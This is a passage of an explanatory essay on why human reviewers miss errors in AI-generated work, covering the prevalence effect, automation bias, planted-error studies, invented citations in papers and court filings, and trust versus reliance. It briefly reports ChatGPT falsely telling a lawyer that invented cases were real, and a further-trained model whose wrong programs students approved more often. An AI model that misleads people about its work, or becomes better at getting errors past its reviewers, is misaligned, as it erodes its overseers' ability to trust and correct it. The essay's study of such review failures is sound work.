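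People also miss a particular kind of target more often when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer could therefore stay alert to an AI system's usual errors and still miss a kind that appears once in a thousand outputs.

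### What a gain in accuracy is worth after review

Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 30%. Multiplying the two figures gives the residual error:

| Error rate | Share of errors missed | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

Residual error falls from 1% to 0.3%, so a tenfold drop in the error rate becomes about a threefold drop after review. The gain would disappear only if the share of errors missed rose by the same factor as the error rate fell, which here would mean that reviewers caught nothing. Smaller improvements are easier to cancel. If the error rate fell only from 10% to 8%, a rise in the share missed from 10% to 12.5% would cancel the gain.

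The search experiments suggest a milder effect. In the luggage task, the share of targets missed rose fourfold as targets became 50 times rarer. If that share rose by the same proportion each time the number of targets halved, halving an AI system's errors would increase the share reviewers miss by about 28%, and residual error would still fall by 36%. A gradual loss of attention therefore reduces the benefit of greater accuracy without cancelling it. A sudden drop in checking is more dangerous, as when a manager decides that a system is now good enough to need only a quick look.

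Checking less can save money and still let more errors through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one AI model review financial drafts written by AI and told it to count each check of a line as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine checks take 27 minutes, so checking everything is better than checking nothing when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (0.045 × 600 minutes = 27). The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one check, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

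These figures show how more accurate drafting can leave more errors after review. If 6% of drafts are wrong, making all nine checks takes the least time overall, and no errors remain. If 5% are wrong, making one check takes the least time, but it leaves errors in 3.4% of drafts. The average total time per draft falls from 27 minutes to about 23, while whoever depends on the drafts gets more errors. The catch rates come from only 25 flawed drafts at each level of checking. The AI reviewer checked more when it was told to expect more errors, though not in the way the paper's model predicted. The experiment doesn't provide direct evidence about people.

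### Complacency and automation bias

In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job can leave people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement.

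Complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor a machine too little because they expect it to work. Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a nurse overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alarm has sounded, and to errors of commission, as when a nurse gives an unnecessary drug because the software recommended it. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that both problems affect experts as well as novices and that attention is central to each.

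Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the system's failures than those with varying reliability.

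This experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability, though it is often read as a warning about highly reliable machines. It also shows that complacency depends on what else people have to do. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. A clerk who reviews AI summaries between phone calls is more like the pilots who had to steer as well as monitor.

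### Wrong advice from AI systems

Recent experiments show that people often follow wrong AI advice even when errors are common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice, so they overstate the harm.

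Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Some cases came with an AI prediction of whether the patient would soon need emergency care, some with AI notes on the relevant data, some with both, and some with neither. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Good performance meant more concern for emergency patients than for others, so a drop of more than 100% presumably means that participants worried more about the patients who were not emergencies. The notes made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction.

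A system that is seldom wrong tends to earn trust, which can affect how closely reviewers check its work. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked 20 doctors to diagnose 30 written cases each. For each case, the doctors made a diagnosis, saw the advice of a simulated AI system that was right about 71% of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. When doctors had at first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower.

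Low trust also had a drawback, because doctors then rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had at first disagreed with, compared with 40% at other times. Nobody assigned the doctors to high or low trust, so some of these differences may reflect which doctors tend to be trusting. But the system's overall accuracy was much the same throughout, which suggests that whether doctors accept its errors depends on more than how often the errors occur.

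Ordinary practice may be less worrying than these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, tested whether doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it does not show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught.

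### How much of this is peculiar to AI

Much of this would also happen with a reliable human colleague. The radiologists who missed rare cancers weren't checking anyone's work, and an editor who has found no mistakes in a writer's last 200 articles will probably read the next one less closely. If a person and an AI system make errors at the same rate, rarity alone is no reason to expect reviewers to miss more of the AI system's errors. The prevalence effect therefore doesn't support step 4 of the argument, but it matters for step 5 because it changes how much a lower error rate is worth.

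The experiments on AI advice don't show how much of the deference is specific to advice from machines either, because none of them had a comparison group that received the same wrong advice from a human colleague. People might defer just as much to a senior consultant.

Error structure can still affect attention by changing how often errors appear among the items a reviewer examines. In the first worked example, 40% of the items over which the author hesitated were wrong, so a reviewer checking those items meets an error every two or three items, while a reviewer checking the uncued system's work at random meets one in every ten. If the search experiments are a guide, the first reviewer will also recognise a larger share of the errors. Cues would then raise *d* as well as *s*, the share of errors that fall among the examined items, and the earlier calculations would understate the value of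 cues. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Steady reliability may also affect how closely reviewers check. In the flight experiment, people monitored automation less well when its reliability was steady than when it varied. A model that doesn't tire resembles the steady automation, whereas a colleague whose work gets careless late on Friday is more like the varying automation.

### Warnings, accountability and training

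Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but later studies suggest that warnings can reduce it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify 60 images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. An AI system gave a recommendation for each image, and its ten errors were all on the same kind of image. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made fewer errors on those images than students who had read nothing about its accuracy. The difference was clear only in the second half of the assisted task, after the uninformed students had come to follow the AI more.

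The uninformed students followed many of the wrong recommendations even though they had a roughly accurate sense of the error rate. They later estimated that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, a general warning about AI errors gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked alone.

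The evidence on training is less direct. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The errors misled physicians despite the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

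Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in an experiment that people using an automated aid made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may do less to counter the effect of rarity itself. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite a study in which filming people as they searched improved detection overall but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets. One possible reason, given in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, is that people have little voluntary control over this part of their behaviour.

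Forcing people to slow down has had mixed results. Becker and colleagues report that the prevalence effect persisted when people had to wait before responding, and when they were shown which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. But in one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, in which lay people answered science questions, a ten-second pause after the AI's advice reduced acceptance of wrong answers when trust was high. A short note on why the AI might be wrong also reduced it, among both lay people and doctors. The notes helped less when they appeared every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

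Adding reviewers can fail to reduce misses when each one misses most of the rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling more people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in a condition where targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of the errors, a majority vote would miss about 65%. An organisation would do better to investigate any item that at least one reviewer flags, although this would produce more false alarms.

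The most promising remedy is to make targets less rare. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays, many or all of which contained a T, and told students afterwards whether one had been there, the students found a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. Airport security already projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases improved detection no more than having two people read each mammogram.

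Becker and colleagues' later experiments suggest that the extra displays work by making targets seem more common, and mainly help people find targets of the same kind. An organisation that planted errors in AI drafts to keep reviewers alert would therefore need to know what the system's real errors look like. Misspelt names, for example, would probably do little to help a reviewer notice an invented court case.

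## Studies of AI errors that passed human review

Step 4 of the argument holds that more AI errors than human errors survive review when the two are equally common. Most of the available evidence comes from studies that measure how many AI errors or human errors people miss, but not both. The two kinds of study usually involve different reviewers doing different work. Many of the studies are planted-error studies, in which researchers give reviewers material containing known errors and count how many they catch.

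### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

Many American health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, and doctors check the drafts before sending them. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 of these drafts to review and edit. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

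Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error, according to a summary by epocrates. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician caught all four. Seven to nine physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft without editing it. At least four others must therefore have edited each draft and still left the error in, so sending drafts unread does not explain all the misses.

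PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% of the physicians found the AI-generated drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, although more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong.

These results show that doctors can miss most of the errors in AI drafts, but the experiment had no drafts by a nurse or a colleague, so we can't tell whether doctors would have caught more errors in those. Some of the errors weren't peculiar to AI, since a busy human assistant could easily misspell a drug or rely on last year's vaccine guidance. At least 13 physicians left the misspelling uncorrected even though it was visible on the page, so a lack of visible signs can't explain every miss.

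Four errors and 20 physicians are too few for a precise estimate, and a simulation may not reflect ordinary practice. Doctors might notice more errors when they know the patient's history and fewer when their inbox is full.

### Experts reviewing AI ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested experts on a different kind of AI output, scores for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and rated each on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had secretly changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They later discarded changes that the experts could not fairly have judged from the video, which left 26 planted errors.

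The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they rated their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10% of the correct scores. If 100 of 1,000 scores were wrong, experts with these rates would reject 44 wrong scores and 90 correct ones. A random selection of 134 scores would contain about 13 errors, so the experts' judgement helped, but they would miss the other 56 errors.

The experts caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They therefore missed nearly half of the four-point errors, in which a score of 1 was given in place of a 5 or the reverse.

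The experts were fairly well placed to catch the planted scores, because they had already scored the videos themselves and had instructions to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them. But teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts' ratings agreed only moderately with one another, so an expert who accepted a planted score may sometimes have thought it reasonable.

Missed errors also did less damage than the catch rate suggests. Experts changed their own rating in only 21% of the cases where they saw a planted error, and some of those changes were away from the wrong score. These experts had an earlier judgement to fall back on, which a reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming a view does not have.

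The researchers chose the planted errors, so the experiment measures how well experts notice a wrong score that appears to come from an AI system. It can't show whether the mistakes AI systems make on their own are harder to notice.

### Invented citations in research papers

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist, giving authors, a title and a journal. Researchers can study these errors without planting any, by looking up the references in published work and counting the invented ones.

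The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles, and three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. Some references never match a database, often because of formatting problems or because the database omits the work, so the researchers used the rate of unmatched references before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

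They also estimated what share of invented references gets through each stage of review. About 79% get past the moderators of arXiv, a preprint server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. To study journals, they found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references. In those versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there after authors, editors and referees had worked on the papers.

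Most other studies count the fabricated references that survived review but have no data on how many reviewers removed. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked papers from three conferences on language technology. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, covered eight conferences on AI and computer security, and counted both references to works they could not find and references with seriously wrong details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education, including papers from the SIGCSE technical symposium. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers.

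| Papers examined | What the researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology (Sakai and colleagues) | Papers with an invented reference | 0.28% in 2024 | 2.59% in 2025 |
| AI and security (Xu and colleagues) | Papers with an invalid reference | 0.89% on average in 2020–24 | 1.61% in 2025 |
| Biomedicine (Topaz and colleagues) | Papers with a fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 in 2023 | 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
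| SIGCSE symposium (*Testing Our Foundations*) | Invented references | 3 in 2025 | 17 in 2026 |

The methods differ, so the table shows trends within each field better than differences between fields. Automatic counts can also be badly wrong. An audit of 50 survey papers on language models originally reported that 17% of their citations led nowhere. Its revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), explains that software reading a PDF can break a genuine identifier or mistake part of a table for a reference. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references, but 16 people searched for them manually for about a month and found that 1,301 were valid.

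Even a reference confirmed to be fabricated may not have come directly from an AI system. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can copy a false reference from Google Scholar or reference-management software.

### Why invented citations pass

An invented citation usually looks right because references follow a strict format, which a model trained on millions of them can reproduce. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 invented citations that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. NeurIPS is a leading AI conference where three to five experts review each paper. Ansari judged that 66 of the citations were complete inventions and that 27 mainly mixed real details with false ones, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. In about a third of the 100, an identifier or link pointed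 to a different, real paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it might see a real paper and stop checking.

Looking correct can't be the only reason these citations passed review. One of the NeurIPS citations listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and its web address as "to be updated". Any reviewer who read that line would have seen that the reference was unfinished, so probably none of them read it. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one.

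For invented citations, *d* (the share of examined errors that a reviewer recognises) can be close to 100%, because searching for the title and comparing the authors, journal and date exposes nearly all of them. But *s* (the share of errors that get examined) is close to zero. If reviewers look up a random 5% of the references, about 95% of the invented ones go undetected, however convincing or clumsy they are.

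Human citation errors also get past reviewers. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that gave the wrong title for a well-known machine-learning paper, and traced the mistake to the "cite" button on a website. They also found a 2022 security conference paper, from before the release of ChatGPT, that cited a nonexistent conference paper. Invented citations are therefore good evidence that AI errors can get past expert reviewers in large numbers, but weak evidence that this happens because AI errors lack the cues of human errors.

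Zhao and colleagues found some signs that could help an editor decide which papers to check. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at about 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, even though the moderators do not systematically check references. The rate was also higher in papers with few authors, less experienced authors or wording typical of AI. But most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, so an editor who checked only obviously poor papers would miss many of them.

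Each reference is easy to look up, so a journal could have a program check them all. Ansari recommends that conferences do this when authors submit papers. This check would not catch a real paper cited for something it doesn't show, which Zhao and colleagues consider a more common and harder problem.

### Invented cases in court

Made-up citations also appear in court filings, but the people who read filings have stronger reasons to look them up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the judge, who fined the lawyers responsible $5,000.

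Large law firms make these mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledged that AI fabrications had caused errors in a court filing.

The invented cases cited in *Mata* looked much like the invented papers cited in NeurIPS papers. The invented cases were caught sooner because the airline's lawyers stood to gain by finding a fault in the brief, whereas a conference referee gains almost nothing by looking up a reference. Whether an error is caught can therefore depend as much on who reads it as on how it looks.

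Court records can't show how often lawyers and judges miss invented cases, because they include only the ones somebody caught. Press lists of AI mistakes have the same limitation, including *AI in journalism*, the running tally that Tobitt (2026) keeps for the trade publication *Press Gazette*. A long list could mean that AI systems make many errors or that readers are good at noticing them.

### Code review

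Companies that sell code-review tools sometimes publish the average number of issues in AI-written and human-written code changes. These figures can suggest which kind of code has more errors, but they don't show whether reviewers miss AI errors more often than human ones. If AI-written changes had twice as many errors but reviewers caught them all, the extra errors would not affect users.

Wen and colleagues measured error detection and found that student programmers approved more of a model's wrong programs after the model had been trained further. But the experiment compared two versions of one AI model, and the students did not review any programs written by humans.

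Reviewers miss errors in human code as well. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had human contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors then reviewed the code. AI models trained to criticise code caught more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. This shows that people can miss bugs in AI-written code that a machine can find. But people had created these bugs, so the result doesn't show that AI-made bugs are harder for people to notice than human-made ones.

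### How many human errors reviewers miss

The best-known measurements of human review come from the medical journal *BMJ*. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a research paper and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues tested 607 reviewers with three papers, each containing nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers had little effect.

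| Study | Reviewers and material | Average share of planted or known errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | Referees, human-written paper | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | Referees, human-written papers | 29–33% |
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians, AI-drafted messages | 33% |
| Dong and colleagues | Teaching experts, AI ratings | 44% |

The tasks are too different for these figures to count against step 4, even though reviewers caught at least as large a share of the errors in AI output. A flaw in how a medical trial assigned its patients may be much harder to spot than a score of 1 for an excellent video. Referees also have less reason to list every error. After finding two serious flaws, a referee may recommend rejection and stop, whereas a physician has to get each message right.

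The table does rule out one argument for step 4. A report that doctors missed two thirds of an AI system's errors is not by itself evidence of a special danger, because referees missed about as large a share of the errors in papers by people.

Planted errors also can't fully test whether human errors come with cues. Someone who plants an error knows it is wrong, so the text lacks the hedges or awkward wording that an author's doubt might have produced. The *BMJ* reviewers may have missed errors partly for this reason. They might have caught more of an unsure author's real mistakes, unless the author had removed every sign of doubt.

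Real mistakes do survive in published work, however. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as faulty formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the errors it reported and confirmed 83.2%. The checker reported an average of 3.8 errors in each NeurIPS paper from 2021, before researchers could use ChatGPT to help them write. If the same share of those were genuine, the authors and referees missed about three errors per paper. The study doesn't show how many others the referees caught.

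Authors' doubts about their published work don't always reach readers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes that he had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in one of his papers, published in a journal in 2023, was entirely correct. When he asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check the paper, it found a mistake in one of the proofs.

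Reviewers can also miss a human-sounding error because they lack the relevant knowledge. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, one video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system detected the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first rated the video, and one mentioned not knowing enough to judge.

### AI errors that experts caught quickly

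Specialists sometimes recognize AI errors easily. In November 2026 a widely shared post on X reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics*, by the computer scientist Durrett (2026), describes how Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, examined a few of these claims about papers he knew.

The first item on the list concerned a paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes. Claude objected to the paper's statement that its simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. Claude's proposed correction was hard to read and relied too heavily on one calibration method, which astronomers generally avoid using alone because it is known to be uncertain. Durrett concludes that many of the supposed human errors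 were AI errors and that experts spotted them quickly.

The case counts against any claim that AI errors are generally invisible to experts, but several things made these errors easier to catch. Torrey already knew the papers, and each item on the list named a paper and the claim to check. An accusation of error also gives people who know the subject a reason to defend the paper, whereas they may not notice a wrong sentence in a routine summary. Whoever published the list had still missed the errors. Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 items, so his findings can't show how many of the others were false.

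Other reports of AI-detected errors have been more accurate. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers, and the AI reported a mistake in five of them. He examined each report and found that all five mistakes were real. Readers therefore can't assume that an AI system's criticism of a published paper is either right or wrong.

Errors in AI-written mathematics can also come to light soon after publication. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, describing progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. The withdrawals don't show what share of the collection's errors people had found.

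*A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a talk in which the astrophysicist and science communicator Paul Sutter unknowingly presented false AI-generated results to his colleagues, one of whom pointed out the problem. A second person with different knowledge may catch an error that the AI system's user missed, which is also true of human mistakes.

EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, a result that pointed to the limits of checking only the final manuscript. A reader who can't see how an AI system obtained its results may be unable to tell that a paper misreports them.

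### Comparing human and AI errors directly

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani compared human and AI falsehoods more directly in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) by having the same people judge both. They showed 697 participants short posts about subjects such as vaccines and climate change, some by Twitter users and others by GPT-3, a model released in 2020. Participants correctly identified 92% of the false posts by people and 89% of those by GPT-3.

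Although the difference is small, it means that readers would accept nearly 40% more of GPT-3's false posts (11 out of 100, compared with about eight out of 100 by people). Step 4 predicts a difference in this direction. However, participants also accepted more of GPT-3's true posts (84%, compared with 72% of those by people). They seem to have found its writing more believable in general, perhaps because it was clearer.

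These posts were also deliberate falsehoods, some of which GPT-3 wrote at the researchers' request. Step 4 is mainly about unintended mistakes in work that a reviewer has agreed to check. A doctor reviewing a colleague's message has more time and knowledge than someone judging a post on social media, and may use different cues.

Knowing that an AI system wrote something may change how carefully people check it. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 participants to check and repair AI-generated code. They told only one randomly chosen group where the code came from. That group performed better and searched more, but also had a higher mental workload. This supports an objection to step 4, that reviewers may make up for the lack of cues in AI work by reading it more closely. The experiment was small, and people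 who use AI tools every day may not stay so careful.

Neither experiment shows whether reviewers of professional work miss more unintentional mistakes when an AI system made them than when a person did. To find out, researchers could give professionals and AI systems the same assignment, collect the mistakes that each makes naturally, and match them for seriousness. Reviewers would then check both kinds of work, with the author labelled correctly, labelled wrongly or not labelled. If they missed more AI errors even when the labels were the same, the cause would be the work itself, but if the difference appeared only when the labels changed, the cause would be what reviewers expect of AI.

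Such an experiment would need to be much larger than the one by Biro and colleagues, which collected 80 judgements of errors (20 physicians times four drafts). If reviewers miss 30% of human errors and 40% of AI errors, then by a standard calculation researchers would need about 350 judgements of each kind of error to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each reviewer judged many errors. Adding 80 judgements of human errors to the Biro experiment would have given only about a 25% chance of detecting that difference.

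## When error structure should decide trust

Step 5 of the argument is that trust should depend on error structure as well as error rate. Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here, because they think people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it.

### Trust and reliance

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that people can betray those who trust them but only disappoint those who merely rely on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a broken alarm clock, which may disappoint its owner but doesn't betray them. On Baier's account, trust depends on another person's goodwill, while reliance can rest on habit or fear. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) describes a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday. It would be odd to say that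 he trusts her to do so.

Hatherley argues that patients can't trust medical AI in Baier's sense, because it has no goodwill towards them. Trust also creates obligations, which an AI system can't bear. If one misdiagnosed a patient who then died, people would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, reach a similar conclusion about honesty, which they define through trust. They think the concept of honesty applies only to systems it makes sense to treat as persons.

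Some accounts of trust don't require a motive. On risk-assessment views, trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low. Critics reply that this erases the difference between trust and reliance. Lee and See's definition of trust covers machines as well as people.

Motives can affect how many errors survive review, although the word people use does not. In an example from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, Connor notices that a draft contract gives him 17% of his business partner's profits instead of the 16% they agreed, and he tells her, so she doesn't have to find the error herself. A system without goodwill could also report such discrepancies if its developers trained it to, but its users would need evidence that it does so dependably. For catching errors, then, a motive matters only through the behaviour it produces, which reviewers can test.

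Because people have no personal relationship with an AI system, they can check its figures without worrying about offending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes decline to monitor others out of respect, and that close monitoring leaves less room for trust. A manager who rechecks every figure from an experienced accountant, for example, may offend her.

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) quotes a definition of mere reliance as acting on the probability that a technology will work. Even for this kind of reliance, the error rate may not be enough, because a user has to decide whether to rely on a particular output, and the probability that it is right may differ greatly from the average.

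Lee and See's standard is that trust should match what a system can do. They use "misuse" to mean relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" to mean rejecting its capabilities. Someone who trusts everything a system produces equally can make both mistakes, such as accepting its invented court cases and retyping its accurate transcripts.

Hatherley cites a contrary view from Bjerring and Busch, who argue that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate source should adopt its verdicts. This is good advice if the source is more accurate on every kind of case. If it is more accurate only on average, the practitioner also needs to know which errors it makes and how much harm they do.

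### A rule for comparing systems

Sort the possible errors into types. For each type *i*, let *fᵢ* be its frequency, *mᵢ* the chance that review misses it and *cᵢ* the cost of each error that gets through. Then

expected loss = Σ *fᵢ* × *mᵢ* × *cᵢ*.

In terms of the earlier formula for residual error, *m* is 1 − *d* × *s*.

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two systems that draft letters to patients. Both make errors in drug doses and clerical errors, such as misspelt street names. System A's wrong doses are usually absurd, such as 100 tablets a day, and staff miss 10% of them. System B's are plausible, and staff miss 60%.

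| Per 1,000 letters | Errors | Chance of a miss | Cost of each miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, clerical | 50 | 20% | $20 | $200 |
| System A, dose | 10 | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| System B, clerical | 10 | 20% | $20 | $40 |
| System B, dose | 10 | 60% | $1,000 | $6,000 |

System A has an error rate of 6% and an expected loss of $1,200. System B has an error rate of 2% and an expected loss of $6,040. The clinic should choose System A, although it makes three times as many errors.

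A large enough improvement in System B would reverse the choice. If its mix of errors stayed the same, its error rate would have to fall about fivefold, to 0.4%. If it made fewer than one error per 1,000 letters, the clinic could choose it without knowing anything about its error structure, because the loss would be below $1,000 even if every error were a wrong dose that staff missed. This guarantee fails only if System B can make a worse kind of error, such as telling a patient to stop taking a drug that keeps them alive.

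Error rate alone ranks systems correctly when *m* × *c* is the same for every error. If nobody reviews the output, *m* is always 1, so the error rate is enough as long as errors do about the same harm. Automatic captions for a large photo archive might be such a case. If full checking takes little effort and catches nearly everything, *m* is close to zero and little harm gets through from either system. The error rate then matters mainly because somebody has to correct each error. When people review only part of the work, the error rate can rank systems wrongly even if all errors are equally harmful. In the first worked example, the hesitant author's work would have been safer than the uncued system's even if every error had done the same harm.

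The formula gives an average, so it ignores whether errors occur together. Ten wrong doses spread over a year have the same expected loss as a one-in-ten chance of 100 wrong doses on a single morning, but a clinic may be unable to cope with 100 at once. An organisation in this position should give extra weight to errors that can occur together.

Professionals already treat tasks differently according to what is at stake. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence, which provides lawyers for Americans who can't afford one. The interviewees saw the most promise in using AI to transcribe and summarise large volumes of evidence. They wanted strict manual verification for legal research, and considered courtroom work and defence strategy least suitable for AI. The consequences of errors explain only part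 of these preferences, since the interviewees also thought courtroom work depends on human relationships.

### Machine-checked proofs

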